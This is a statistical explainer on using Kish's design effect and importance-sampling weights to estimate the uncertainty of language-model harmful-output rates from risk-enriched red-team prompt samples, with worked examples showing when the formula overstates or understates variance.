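# Kish's design effect and the uncertainty of harmful-output rates estimated from unequally sampled red-team prompts

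## Estimating a harmful-output rate from prompts drawn with unequal probability

The harmful-output rate of a language model is the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to a prompt drawn from a stated distribution, such as the traffic of a chat service. Developers and outside testers estimate it by running the model on a sample of prompts and having people, or another model, judge the outputs. Serious harms are rare in ordinary use, so red-teamers (testers who try to provoke failures) often draw risky prompts far more often than users send them, then weight the results to match the distribution they care about. The weights correct the average but also change its uncertainty. Survey statisticians approximate that change with Leslie Kish's design effect, which uses the spread of the weights to convert the sample size into an equivalent number of unweighted observations.

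Some notation helps. The *target distribution*, p, is the distribution of prompts to which the rate refers, and p(x) is the probability of prompt x under it. Let y equal 1 if the judge calls an output harmful and 0 otherwise. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can give y = 0 on one run and y = 1 on the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), some queries produced a harmful output only after 10,000 or more attempts. Each prompt therefore has its own probability of harm, h(x), and the harmful-output rate θ is the average of those probabilities over the target distribution:

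θ = Σ p(x) h(x)

One output per prompt is enough to estimate θ, because y equals h(x) on average (several outputs from one prompt are not independent evidence).

### A rate belongs to a distribution of prompts

θ depends on p as well as on the model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on two kinds of prompts. In ChatGPT traffic, a grader model found harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 assistant turns. On OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that had already made a model misbehave, the harassment rate was 21.0%, more than 300 times as high. For hate, the rates were 39.0 per 100,000 and 5.7%, a ratio of about 150, so no single factor converts one kind of rate into the other. The ranking of harms also changes. Sexual content was the most frequent of the nine comparable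 categories in traffic, at 110.2 per 100,000, but on the challenging set it was well below both harassment and violence.

Both sets of figures can be correct because they measure different things. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on test sets built from difficult cases "are not representative of average production traffic". In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that an attack success rate (the share of red-team attacks that a judge counts as successful) estimates a quantity that is undefined until the testers specify a distribution of harmful prompts and the criteria for success.

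"Production traffic" also needs a definition. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, enterprise accounts, API traffic and conversations with file attachments, among others, so their p describes only the remaining traffic. That p also changes over time, and rates often varied more within a single model's deployment than between models. Outside testers cannot see the logs, so they have to use a substitute. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and its predictions were within roughly a factor of three of the production rates on average. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, replacing recent traffic with WildChat raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. This increase comes from using the wrong p, and a standard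 error does not include it because a standard error measures only random sampling variation.

### Rare harms make uniform sampling expensive

The simplest test samples uniformly from the target distribution, so that every user turn has the same chance of selection, and counts the harmful outputs. An invented example shows what this costs. Suppose a cheap classifier flags 5% of a service's prompts as risky, and the model gives a harmful output to 10% of those. The other 95% are ordinary prompts, and the model gives a harmful output to 0.1% of them. Then

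θ = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.00595, or 0.595%.

A uniform sample of 2,000 prompts would contain about 1,900 ordinary and 100 flagged ones, and yield about 12 harmful outputs. Another sample of the same size might yield 8, or 16. The *variance* of an estimate is its average squared distance from its own mean over imagined repetitions of the whole test, and the *standard error* is the square root of the variance. For n independent draws from p the variance is θ(1 − θ)/n, which here gives

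standard error = √(0.00595 × 0.99405 / 2,000) = 0.00172, or 0.172 percentage points.

A *95% interval* is usually the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the estimate is roughly normally distributed and the standard error is right, intervals made this way contain θ in about 95% of repetitions. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) checked the 99% intervals in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, a study of rare failures on mathematical word problems, by drawing 100 independent samples and counting how many of the intervals contained the true rate. In the invented example, an estimate exactly equal to θ would have a 95% interval from about 0.26% to 0.93%. The upper end is more than three times the lower end, even with 2,000 judged outputs.

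For a rare harm, the standard error as a fraction of θ is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of harmful outputs. With 12 expected harmful outputs, it is 29%. Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 harmful outputs, or about 16,800 uniform draws in the example and 158,000 at GPT-5.4's harassment rate. Kim and colleagues do the same calculation for a failure rate of one in 100,000 and get ten million draws.

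A test may turn up no failures if their true rate is low enough. As Sheahan and Carroll note, a failure needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations. The relevant prompts may also be rare. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so 2,000 uniformly sampled messages would most likely include none. Failures missed in testing can still appear in deployment, where the number of queries is often orders of magnitude larger. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) focuses on this difference in scale.

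Most of the wasted draws go to ordinary prompts, which take up 1,900 of the 2,000 draws in the example and produce about two harmful outputs. An ideal sampler would draw only the cases that fail, in proportion to their frequency in the target distribution, but as *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) points out, that requires having the labels before sampling starts. Testers instead use a proxy, such as a classifier's flag or a risk score.

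Proxies can work well. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that samples posts rather than prompts. Adding a risk score to the sampling raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas. Kim and colleagues used an algorithm to learn which variants of a word problem a model tends to get wrong, and then needed up to 156 times fewer runs for an interval of the same width. That largest reduction came from one model on one problem template. The reduction was less than 20-fold for every other pairing of model and template, and a few pairings showed none. For harmful outputs, Williams and colleagues suggest that future work could reach failures too rare for their uniform samples by skewing the sample towards misbehaviour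 and then correcting for the bias.

### Weights and the two estimators

The *selection distribution*, q, is the distribution from which the test draws its prompts. Suppose the testers in the example make 2,000 independent draws, each with an equal chance of coming from the ordinary or the flagged group, and that prompts within each group keep the relative frequencies they have in traffic. The plain share of harmful outputs would then average 5.05%, halfway between 0.1% and 10%. That is the rate for users who send flagged prompts half the time, which real users do not. The same problem arises in other kinds of measurement. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long-running real conversations, has one sample of user turns that represents the traffic and another enriched with turns that need memory. It never pools the two when reporting rates, because a pooled rate would describe neither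 population.

Weighting offers a way to use an enriched sample anyway. The *weight* of a prompt is its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the selection distribution:

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

An ordinary prompt in the example has weight 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 because the test draws ordinary prompts about half as often as users send them. A flagged prompt has weight 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 because the test draws flagged prompts ten times as often as users send them. A prompt's frequency within its group appears in both p and q, so it cancels.

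The *known-total estimator* adds up w times y over the sample and divides by n, the number of draws. To see why it recovers θ, take the average of w times y under the selection distribution:

Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x) = Σ p(x) h(x) = θ

The q cancels, so the estimator averages exactly θ over repeated tests, which means it is *unbiased*. Survey statisticians call it the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, and in simulation work the technique is called importance sampling. Kim and colleagues state that it requires only that q(x) be above zero wherever p(x)h(x) is. If users send some kind of prompt that can lead to harm and the test can never draw it, the estimate misses that harm, and weighting cannot correct the omission.

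Dividing by n makes sense because the weights average 1 under q, so their expected total is n. The *self-normalised estimator* divides by the total that the sample actually produced:

self-normalised estimate = Σ w y / Σ w

Li (2025), in *Statistical Simulation*, writes the target of this estimator as a ratio of two averages under q. The average of w times y is θ and the average of w is 1, so the ratio converges to θ as the number of draws grows. In a finite sample the denominator is random, which causes a small bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The condition on q is also slightly stricter, since the test must be able to draw every prompt in the target distribution, including harmless ones. In exchange, testers need to know the weights only up to a constant factor. If they know that an ordinary prompt should count 19 times as much as a flagged one, they can compute the estimate without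 knowing that the weights are 1.9 and 0.1. Survey statisticians call this the Hájek or ratio estimator. Dobi and colleagues use the ratio form for their overall estimate, and for parts of the platform they divide by a known total when one is available from the logs.

The estimate requires the draw probabilities, at least relative to each other. A collection of prompts that once caused failures, like the Challenging Prompts, usually comes without them, so its results can't be weighted by inverse probability. Williams and colleagues had to convert that set's results into traffic rates by fitting a curve to three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, the curve gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the measured rate was 11.4.

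### One sample worked through

Suppose the coin tosses come out exactly even, and the judge finds one harmful output from the 1,000 ordinary prompts and 100 from the 1,000 flagged ones.

| | Ordinary | Flagged | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of target distribution (p) | 95% | 5% | 100% |
| Chance per draw (q) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Weight (w) | 1.9 | 0.1 | |
| True harm rate | 0.1% | 10% | 0.595% |
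| Prompts in the sample | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful outputs | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Sum of weights | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Sum of w times y | 1.9 | 10 | 11.9 |

Both estimators give 11.9/2,000 = 0.595%. This equals θ because each group in the example produces harmful outputs at exactly its true rate, and the two estimates agree because the even split makes the weights add up to 2,000. They differ if the sample instead has 1,020 ordinary prompts with 1 harmful output and 980 flagged prompts with 98. The sum of w times y is then 11.7 and the weights add up to 2,036, so the known-total estimate is 11.7/2,000 = 0.585% and the self-normalised estimate is 11.7/2,036 = 0.575%.

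The sample contains 101 harmful outputs, where a uniform sample of the same size would have had about 12, but the count is a poor guide to the precision of the 0.595% estimate because the outputs have very unequal weights. Each harmful output from a flagged prompt adds 0.005 percentage points to the estimate, while the single one from an ordinary prompt adds 0.095. With no harmful outputs from ordinary prompts, the estimate would have been 0.500%; with two, it would have been 0.690%. Owen (2018) notes in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also produce infinite variance. The variance here is finite because there are only two weights, both finite, but it could still be large. The standard error of the weighted sample should therefore be compared with the 0.172 percentage points that 2,000 uniform draws would give.

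## Kish's design effect: two derivations and what they assume

Survey statisticians make this comparison with a ratio of variances. Kish named it the *design effect* in *Survey Sampling* (1965). It is the variance of an estimate under the design that a survey actually used, divided by the variance the estimate would have in a simple random sample of the same size. For a test with weighted prompts,

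true design effect = (variance of the weighted estimate from n prompts drawn from q) / (variance of the plain share from n prompts drawn from p)

A design effect of 2 means the weighted sample is only as precise as a uniform sample half its size. Dividing n by the design effect gives this equivalent size, called the *effective sample size*. Multiplying the standard error from a uniform sample of size n by the square root of the design effect gives the standard error of the weighted estimate. Kish later distinguished two versions of the design effect, which differ in whether the comparison sample may include the same unit twice. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, ignore the difference because it is negligible when the sample is a small part of the population. It is negligible here too, since 2,000 prompts are a tiny part of a chat service's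 traffic.

Each estimate has its own design effect, even within one survey. In an example from a 2017–2018 US health survey, Zipf and Valliant (2025, *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*) report a design effect of 2.04 for the mean body mass index and 20.7 for the total, using the same people, measurements and weights for both.

Testers can't use the true design effect directly, because its numerator is the variance they are trying to find. Kish's formula for unequal weights avoids this problem by using only the weights.

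### The weighting formula

The *coefficient of variation* of the weights, CV, is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Kish's approximation is

Kish design effect = 1 + CV² = n Σw² / (Σw)²

and the corresponding effective sample size is

Kish effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the running example, 1,000 prompts have weight 1.9 and 1,000 have weight 0.1. The weights add up to 2,000 and their squares add up to 1,000 × 3.61 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 3,620, so the effective sample size is 2,000² / 3,620 = 1,105 and the design effect is 2,000 / 1,105 = 1.81. The other form gives the same answer, since the weights have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.9, and 1 + 0.9² = 1.81. Multiplying every weight by the same positive constant would not change the effective sample size or the design effect.

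Putting 1,105 in place of 2,000 in the formula for a uniform sample gives

standard error = √(0.00595 × 0.99405 / 1,105) = 0.00231, or 0.231 percentage points.

The 95% interval around 0.595% then runs from about 0.14% to 1.05%, which is wider than the interval of 0.26% to 0.93% from 2,000 uniform draws. By this calculation, enrichment made the estimate less precise. The testers judged 2,000 outputs but got the precision of 1,105 uniform draws, even though they found more harmful outputs. Whether this is right depends on how the formula is derived.

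Kish gave a version of the formula in 1965, combined it with a correction for clustered samples in 1987, and restated it in a 1992 article on weighting for unequal selection probabilities. Kalton and colleagues note that many of the relationships in that article had been in print for decades. For a population of two groups, one with weights 20 times the other's, their table gives a design effect of 1.86 when the smaller group makes up 5% of the population and 5.51 when the groups are equally large. According to Zipf and Valliant, practitioners often apply the formula to more complicated samples than it was meant for because it is easy to compute.

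### The survey derivation: fixed weights and equal variances

Kish reached the formula partly by intuition and warned that his 1987 treatment "may be incomplete and imperfect". Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish’s formula for design effects*, supplied a statistical model from which it follows. Their version covers clustered samples too, and multiplies the weighting formula by a factor for clusters that equals 1 when there are none. Without clusters, the derivation takes three lines. It treats the weights w₁, …, wₙ as fixed numbers and the outcomes y₁, …, yₙ as random, and starts from the variance of the weighted mean:

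Var(Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ) = Var(Σ wᵢyᵢ) / (Σ wᵢ)²

= [Σ wᵢ² Var(yᵢ) + Σ wᵢwⱼ Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ)] / (Σ wᵢ)²

= σ² Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)²

The first line takes the denominator out of the variance, which requires the sum of the weights to be constant. The second line applies the general rule for the variance of a sum, and its second total runs over all pairs of different observations. The third line assumes that every covariance is zero and every outcome has the same variance σ². The mean of a simple random sample would have variance σ²/n, and dividing the third line by that gives Kish's formula, n Σw² / (Σw)².

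The derivation therefore has three premises, which hold to different degrees in the running example.

- The weights are constants. This is true if the testers draw exactly 1,000 prompts from each group every time. If they toss a coin for each draw, the list of weights changes from one repetition to the next. The sample with 1,020 ordinary and 980 flagged prompts has an effective sample size of 1,123 instead of 1,105.
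- The outcomes are uncorrelated. Independent draws with one output each satisfy this.
- Every outcome has the same variance. A 0/1 outcome with harm rate h has variance h(1 − h), which is 0.000999 for an ordinary prompt and 0.09 for a flagged one. The second figure is 90 times the first.

The model of Gabler and colleagues does not specify the group means, but the comparison variance σ²/n describes n draws from the target distribution only if the groups have equal means as well as equal variances. If the means differ, some of the variation in a uniform sample comes from the chance mix of groups, and the sample is less precise than σ²/n implies. Kalton and colleagues show that with equal variances and unequal means, the true design effect is lower than Kish's formula gives. The formula then measures only the loss of precision relative to a sample that takes each group in exact proportion to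 its size.

For a harmful-output rate, these two conditions usually hold or fail together, because two groups with different harm rates also have different variances unless the rates add up to 100%.

#### How much the equal-variance premise matters

Unequal variances between regions often matter little in ordinary household surveys. Kalton and colleagues point out that the variance of a proportion stays between 0.16 and 0.25 when the proportion is between 20% and 80%. They consider a country with 80% of its people in one region and 20% in another, and a survey that interviews 1,000 people in each. Kish's formula gives a design effect of 1.36. If 50% of people in the larger region and 80% in the smaller one have a characteristic, the true design effect is 1.35. If the percentages are swapped, it is a little under 1.2. Kalton and colleagues conclude that the formula is adequate for most planning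 purposes even when the variances differ somewhat.

The result changes when one region's proportion is near zero. With 5% in the larger region and 50% in the smaller, the true design effect is 0.67, so the unequal sample is more precise than a simple random sample of the same size. Its 2,000 interviews give the same precision as about 3,000 from a simple random sample, but Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 1,471. Part of the gain comes from fixing the number of interviews in each region. The unequal sample also has 8% less variance than a sample that fixes those numbers in proportion to population, because it oversamples the region where people differ more from one another.

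Kish's formula can't produce a figure like 0.67, because 1 + CV² is never below 1. The formula assumes equal variances, and when every observation is equally noisy, unequal weights can only reduce precision. Business surveys, where variances differ greatly between kinds of firm, sample the more variable groups at higher rates to increase precision.

A hospital example from Zipf and Valliant shows how large the error can get. To estimate total expenditure, they sampled 50 mental health organisations with probability proportional to the number of beds. Kish's formula gave a design effect of 6.26, or an effective sample size of 8. A formula that uses the relation between expenditure and selection probability gave 0.71, or an effective sample size of 70. Sampling large hospitals more often is efficient here because they spend more. Zipf and Valliant call the Kish figure "completely misleading"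 in this case and describe the formula's assumptions as extremely restrictive. Not all of the gap is due to unequal variances, because the example estimates a total rather than a mean, and Kish's formula was never meant for totals.

### Haphazard weights

Kish's formula works for what he called *haphazard* weighting, where the weights vary for reasons unrelated to the mean or variance of the outcome. For example, a survey might pick households with equal probability and then interview one person in each. Once a household is chosen, someone who lives alone is certain to be interviewed, but someone in a household of four has a one in four chance and so needs four times the weight. For many questions household size is irrelevant, so the weights add noise without correcting anything. Much the same would happen in a red-team test if the prompt collection accidentally listed some prompts twice.

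Spencer (2000) notes in *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting* that if the weights are uncorrelated with the outcome, as assumed here, an unweighted estimate "would serve as well or better". The unweighted average then already estimates the right value, and with equal variances it has the smallest variance of any weighted average.

The running example would fit the premise if ordinary and flagged prompts both produced harmful outputs at a rate of 0.595%. The weighted estimate would then have a standard error of 0.231 percentage points, exactly as Kish's formula gives. The plain share of harmful outputs among the 2,000 prompts would estimate the same rate with a standard error of 0.172 points, so the testers could drop the weights. Kish's formula therefore gives the increase in variance from weighting when weighting is unnecessary. In the actual example, the two rates differ,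 so the premise fails, and the testers need weights because the plain share is far too high.

Spencer's point matters less for the surveys Kish had in mind, because statisticians rarely know in advance that the weights are irrelevant to an outcome. Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, observe that in practice few people are willing to assume it. A survey may also ask hundreds of questions, and its analysts usually apply one set of weights to all of them. Weighting then removes bias from some of the answers and increases the variance of others, and Kish's formula estimates that increase. Little and Vartivarian accept the formula as a good approximation for outcomes only weakly related to the weights, and say that it does not apply to the rest. Red-teamers who choose prompts by a risk score deliberately relate the weights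 to the outcome, so the formula does not apply to their estimates, at least for the harms that the score predicts.

The formula also belongs to one of the two estimators, the self-normalised one. Spencer's own formula is for totals, so it carries over to the known-total estimator. Under haphazard weighting it reduces to approximately

1 + CV² + CV² × (mean of y)² / (variance of y)

For a 0/1 outcome the last fraction is θ/(1 − θ). At a rate of 0.595% the extra term is 0.005, which raises the design effect from 1.81 to 1.815. For an outcome that occurs half the time, the extra term would be 0.81 and the design effect 2.62. So when weights are haphazard and harms are rare, the testers' choice of estimator makes almost no difference to Kish's figure.

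### The importance-sampling derivation: random weights

People who run simulations derived the same formula in a different way. In importance sampling, the weights are random because each one depends on which item the sampler draws. Augustine Kong sketched an approximation that allows for this in a 1992 technical report at the University of Chicago, and Kong, Liu and Wong applied it to a missing-data problem in 1994. It became a standard rule of thumb, although nobody had published the whole argument in one place. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) filled in the missing steps and examined each one in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*.

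The derivation gives the variance of the self-normalised estimate. E_q, Var_q and Cov_q are the mean, variance and covariance over draws from the selection distribution, and E_p, Var_p and Cov_p are the same quantities over draws from the target distribution. The derivation starts by ignoring the estimator's bias, because its square shrinks in proportion to 1/n² while the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The bias has little effect in a large sample but can be substantial in a small one.

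The first Taylor step deals with the ratio. Let A be the sample average of w times y and B the sample average of w, so that the estimate is A/B. Over repeated tests A averages θ and B averages 1. When both are close to those values, the ratio is close to a straight-line approximation:

A/B ≈ θ + (A − θ) − θ(B − 1)

Taking the variance of the right-hand side gives

Var(A/B) ≈ (1/n) × [Var_q(wy) + θ² Var_q(w) − 2θ Cov_q(w, wy)]

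Because w = p/q, an average under q that contains a factor of w equals an average under p without that factor. For instance, E_q[w²y²] = E_p[wy²]. Rewriting every term this way turns the bracket into

E_p[wy²] − 2θ E_p[wy] + θ² E_p[w]

which is the same as E_p[w(y − θ)²]. So far the only approximations are the neglect of the bias and the straight line, and both improve as n grows.

Kong's second Taylor step removes the outcome from the weighted average. It expands wy² around the means of w and y and keeps terms up to second order:

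E_p[wy²] ≈ θ² E_p[w] + Var_p(y) E_p[w] + 2θ Cov_p(w, y)

With this in place of E_p[wy²], nearly everything cancels. What remains is

Var(A/B) ≈ (1/n) × Var_p(y) × E_p[w]

Var_p(y)/n is the variance of the rate estimated from a uniform sample of n prompts, so the design effect is approximately E_p[w]. This equals E_q[w²], which is 1 + Var_q(w) because the weights average 1 under q. In the running example, E_p[w] = 0.95 × 1.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.81.

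#### The dropped remainder

The second expansion leaves out a single term. Elvira and colleagues write it as E_p[(w − E_p[w])(y − θ)²], which is the covariance, under the target distribution, between the weight and the squared deviation of the outcome from θ. Putting it back gives a design effect that is correct for large samples:

true design effect ≈ 1 + Var_q(w) + Cov_p(w, (y − θ)²) / Var_p(y)

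Omitting the covariance causes the same proportional error at any sample size, whereas the error in the first Taylor step shrinks as the sample grows. The covariance is zero if the outcome is as variable among heavily weighted prompts as among lightly weighted ones, which is close to the equal-variance premise of Gabler and colleagues. If the most unusual outcomes come from prompts with large weights, the covariance is positive and Kish's formula understates the variance. If they come from prompts with small weights, as harmful outputs should when a risk score works, the covariance is negative and the formula overstates the variance.

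Testers can estimate 1 + Var_q(w) by replacing the averages over q with averages over the sample, which gives n Σw² / (Σw)² again. Elvira and colleagues could not find this step in Kong's report or in any published article. They found it only in a 2010 blog post by one of them, Robert.

They also object that the derivation requires weights that average exactly 1, but people apply the result to weights known only up to a constant. The result therefore gives the same figure for the known-total and self-normalised estimators, although their variances generally differ.

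The survey derivation and Kong's derivation give the same formula under different assumptions about what varies between repetitions. Owen's *Monte Carlo* contains a fixed-weight calculation like the survey one, which Elvira and colleagues discuss as an illustration of how a few dominant weights leave the rest of the sample contributing little to the estimate. They consider it far from realistic for importance sampling, where the weights are random and usually related to the outcomes they multiply. Kong's derivation allows for random weights, but its last approximation, like the fixed-weight calculation, leaves out the relation between weights and outcomes.

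### Bounds and test cases

Elvira and colleagues note that, because of these shortcuts, Kish's formula always gives an effective sample size between 1 and n. It gives n when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. The true effective sample size can fall outside this range. It is zero for an estimator with infinite variance, yet the formula still returns at least 1. It can also exceed n, because a good selection distribution can make an estimate from n weighted draws more precise than one from n draws from the target. With the known-total estimator and a perfect selection distribution, the variance would be zero. Testers enrich a sample in the hope of such a gain, but Kish's formula cannot show it because its result never exceeds n.

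Another consequence is that the formula uses only the weights, not the outcome or the prompts themselves. It gives 1,105 for the running example whether y records harassment, malware or spelling mistakes, though the same sample can estimate the rate of one well and another badly. Simulation algorithms often have a *resampling* stage, which copies some items, discards others and then gives all the remaining items the same weight. The formula then returns n, even if all n items are copies of a single original.

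Elvira and colleagues tested the approximation on a problem with a known answer: estimating the mean of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 from 4, 16 or 256 weighted draws. In one experiment, the selection distribution had the same width as the target distribution but a centre set between 0 and 3. The formula overstated the true effective sample size at every sample size, and the gap widened as the centre moved away from 0.

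For large samples in this case, if the centre is off by μ, Kish's design effect is e^(μ²), while the true one is (1 + μ²) e^(μ²). With a shift of 1, Kish's formula gives 256 draws an effective sample size of 94, but the true figure is about 47. The results differ because Kish's formula omits the covariance. Values in the tail opposite the shift are rare in the sample, so they have very large weights, and they are also among the values furthest from the mean.

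In a second experiment, the selection distribution had the right centre but the wrong width, with a standard deviation between 0.6 and 3.6. The formula now erred in both directions. With 256 draws and a wide selection distribution, it understated the true effective sample size. At a standard deviation of 2, the large-sample algebra gives a Kish design effect of 1.51 and a true one of 0.86, so the formula gives an effective sample size of 169 when the true value is about 296. This happens because a wide distribution produces extreme values more often than the target does. Those values contribute most to the variance of the mean, and here they have small weights. Elvira and colleagues use this result against the common belief that a low effective sample size is at least a reliable sign of a problem.

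They also tried a target with three separate bumps, centred at −3, 0 and 3. One scheme drew the same fixed number of values from each bump. Every weight was 1, so the formula gave an effective sample size of n, but the true one was about seven times as large because fixing the numbers removed the variation that comes from drawing more values from one bump than another. A survey that samples each region in exact proportion to its population gains in the same way, as Kalton and colleagues show, though seldom by as much.

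Their rare-event example makes a different point, because the formula is correct there. They sampled directly from the normal distribution to estimate the probability of a value beyond some cut-off. All the weights were equal, so both the true and the approximate effective sample size were n. As they moved the cut-off outwards, the error relative to the probability being estimated grew without limit. Effective sample size compares one design with another and doesn't measure whether n draws are enough. The 2,000 uniform prompts in the running example also have an effective sample size of 2,000, but the standard error of their estimate is still 29% of the rate.

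These are toy problems with smooth, continuous outcomes, and none involves a language model. They show that the formula can err in either direction even with independent draws and exactly known weights. The size of the error on a real set of prompts depends on how the weights relate to the harm in question.

### The case for a number without the outcome

Kong, Liu and Wong acknowledged in 1994 that there was no guarantee that the remainder could be ignored, but they thought it "nice" that the formula did not involve the quantity being averaged. This is of some use in red-team testing, where a test may report a dozen categories of harm from one set of prompts, each with its own true design effect. Kish's formula gives a single figure for all of them, and testers can compute it from the weights before the model has produced any output. An effective sample size of 15 from 2,000 prompts would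 show that a handful of prompts hold most of the total weight.

On this reading, the formula measures how uneven the weights are. Elvira and colleagues show that it is a simple function of the distance between the actual weights, scaled to sum to 1, and equal weights. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (Martino and Elvira, 2026) connects the formula and related ones to entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The logarithm of Kish's effective sample size is one of the Rényi entropies, a standard family. Measuring unevenness this way doesn't require equal variances or haphazard weights, but both assumptions are needed to divide θ(1 − θ) by the effective sample size and use the square root as a standard error.

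Elvira and colleagues reply that leaving out the outcome is convenient but makes the approximation loose. How well a sample works depends on how closely the selection distribution follows the target distribution multiplied by the quantity of interest, and no function of the weights alone can capture that. They suggest a version of the effective sample size that includes the outcome, and point out that one can estimate the terms Kong approximated away from the same sample. In a red-team test, Kish's formula is therefore much easier to justify before judging than after. Once the judge has labelled the 2,000 outputs, the testers have a y for every w and can estimate E_p[w(y − θ)²] directly.

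## When risky prompts are drawn more often on purpose

Kish's formula assumes that weights are haphazard, meaning unrelated to the outcome. Sampling by a risk score that works breaks this assumption, because the prompts most likely to produce harmful outputs get the smallest weights. According to training material on ReStore, an online archive for research methods, unequal selection tends to increase standard errors unless a survey deliberately oversamples the part of the population where the item of interest is very rare or very variable.

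### The design effect for a yes-or-no outcome

The starting point is the variance of the self-normalised estimate as it stood after the first Taylor step, before Kong dropped the covariance between weights and squared deviations:

n × variance ≈ E_p[w(y − θ)²]

Owen gives the same variance but notes that it is the variance of the *linearised* estimate, a straight-line approximation to the ratio, and not of the ratio itself.

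When y is 0 or 1, the squared deviation (y − θ)² has only two possible values. It is (1 − θ)² for a harmful output, which happens with probability θ, and θ² for a harmless one, which happens with probability 1 − θ. Let W₁ be the mean weight of the prompts behind harmful outputs and W₀ the mean weight of the prompts behind harmless ones, both averaged over the target distribution. (A prompt that causes harm on 10% of runs counts for 10% of its frequency in W₁ and 90% in W₀.) Then

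E_p[w(y − θ)²] = θ(1 − θ)² W₁ + (1 − θ)θ² W₀

Dividing by the variance of a single uniform draw, θ(1 − θ), gives

true design effect ≈ (1 − θ) W₁ + θ W₀

Kish's design effect is the mean weight over the whole target distribution:

Kish design effect = θ W₁ + (1 − θ) W₀

The two formulas contain the same two mean weights, but with their shares swapped. When harm is rare, Kish's figure is close to the mean weight of harmless prompts, while the true design effect is close to the mean weight of harmful ones. Harmless outputs make up most of the traffic, but each one's value is so close to the average, θ, that it adds little to the variance.

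If testers already know Kish's design effect, which is the overall mean weight W, they can get the true one without W₀:

true design effect ≈ [θW + (1 − 2θ)W₁] / (1 − θ)

Kish's design effect minus the true one is (1 − 2θ)(W₀ − W₁). When fewer than half of outputs are harmful, Kish's formula overstates the variance if harmful outputs come from prompts with smaller weights on average than harmless outputs do, and understates it if they come from prompts with larger weights. At a rate of exactly 50%, the formula is correct for any weights because harmful and harmless outputs are equally far from the average. A rate near 50% is possible if the target distribution is a collection of attacks, but not if it is ordinary traffic.

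### One set of weights, four harms

In the running example, flagged prompts contribute 0.005 to the rate of 0.00595 and ordinary prompts contribute 0.00095. The mean weight behind harmful outputs is therefore

W₁ = (0.005 × 0.1 + 0.00095 × 1.9) / 0.00595 = 0.387

and W₀ is 1.819. The true design effect is 0.99405 × 0.387 + 0.00595 × 1.819 = 0.396, which is close to W₁ alone. The 2,000 weighted prompts have an effective sample size of about 5,050, and

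standard error = √(0.00595 × 0.99405 / 5,050) = 0.00108, or 0.108 percentage points.

Kish's formula gave a standard error of 0.231 percentage points, 2.1 times the correct value. This made the weighted design look less precise than uniform sampling, which has a standard error of 0.172 points, when it is clearly more precise. For an estimate of 0.595%, the correct standard error gives a 95% interval of 0.38% to 0.81%, while Kish's formula gives 0.14% to 1.05%.

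The gain in precision is still much smaller than one might expect from the number of harmful outputs. The enriched sample contains about 101 of them, but 5,050 uniform draws would give an equally precise estimate with only about 30. About three quarters of the variance comes from harmful outputs on ordinary prompts, although only one such output is expected in the sample. A classifier that flagged more of the prompts that produce these outputs would improve precision more than further draws from the flagged group would.

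Other harms can have quite different design effects in the same sample. The table shows four invented harms, each with a rate of 0.595%, measured on the same 2,000 prompts with weights of 1.9 and 0.1. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Rate among ordinary prompts | Rate among flagged prompts | W₁ | True design effect | True standard error | Kish standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
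| 0% | 11.9% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.057 | 0.231 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.108 | 0.231 |
| 0.595% | 0.595% | 1.81 | 1.81 | 0.231 | 0.231 |
| 0.62% | 0.12% | 1.88 | 1.88 | 0.236 | 0.231 |

Kish's formula gives the same answer in every row but is correct only in the third, where the flag is unrelated to harm. In the first row, where all the harm comes from flagged prompts, its standard error is four times too large.

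Design effects also varied widely between quantities in a simulation of oil stocks at an electric utility. In *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, Hesterberg (1995) estimated the probability that the utility would run short of oil in winter, which was about 0.3%, along with several routine quantities such as monthly inventory. Half of the simulated winters came from the original distribution and half from distributions shifted towards cold weather, high demand and low supply. Hesterberg ran 1,600 experiments of 500 winters each. Measured by variance, the design with the self-normalised estimator was 50 times as efficient as unweighted simulation for the probability of a shortage, but only 0.83 times as efficient for the December inventory. The same set of weights therefore gave design effects of 0.02 and 1.2. Because the weights could not exceed 2, Kish's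 design effect had to be between 1 and 2 for both quantities.

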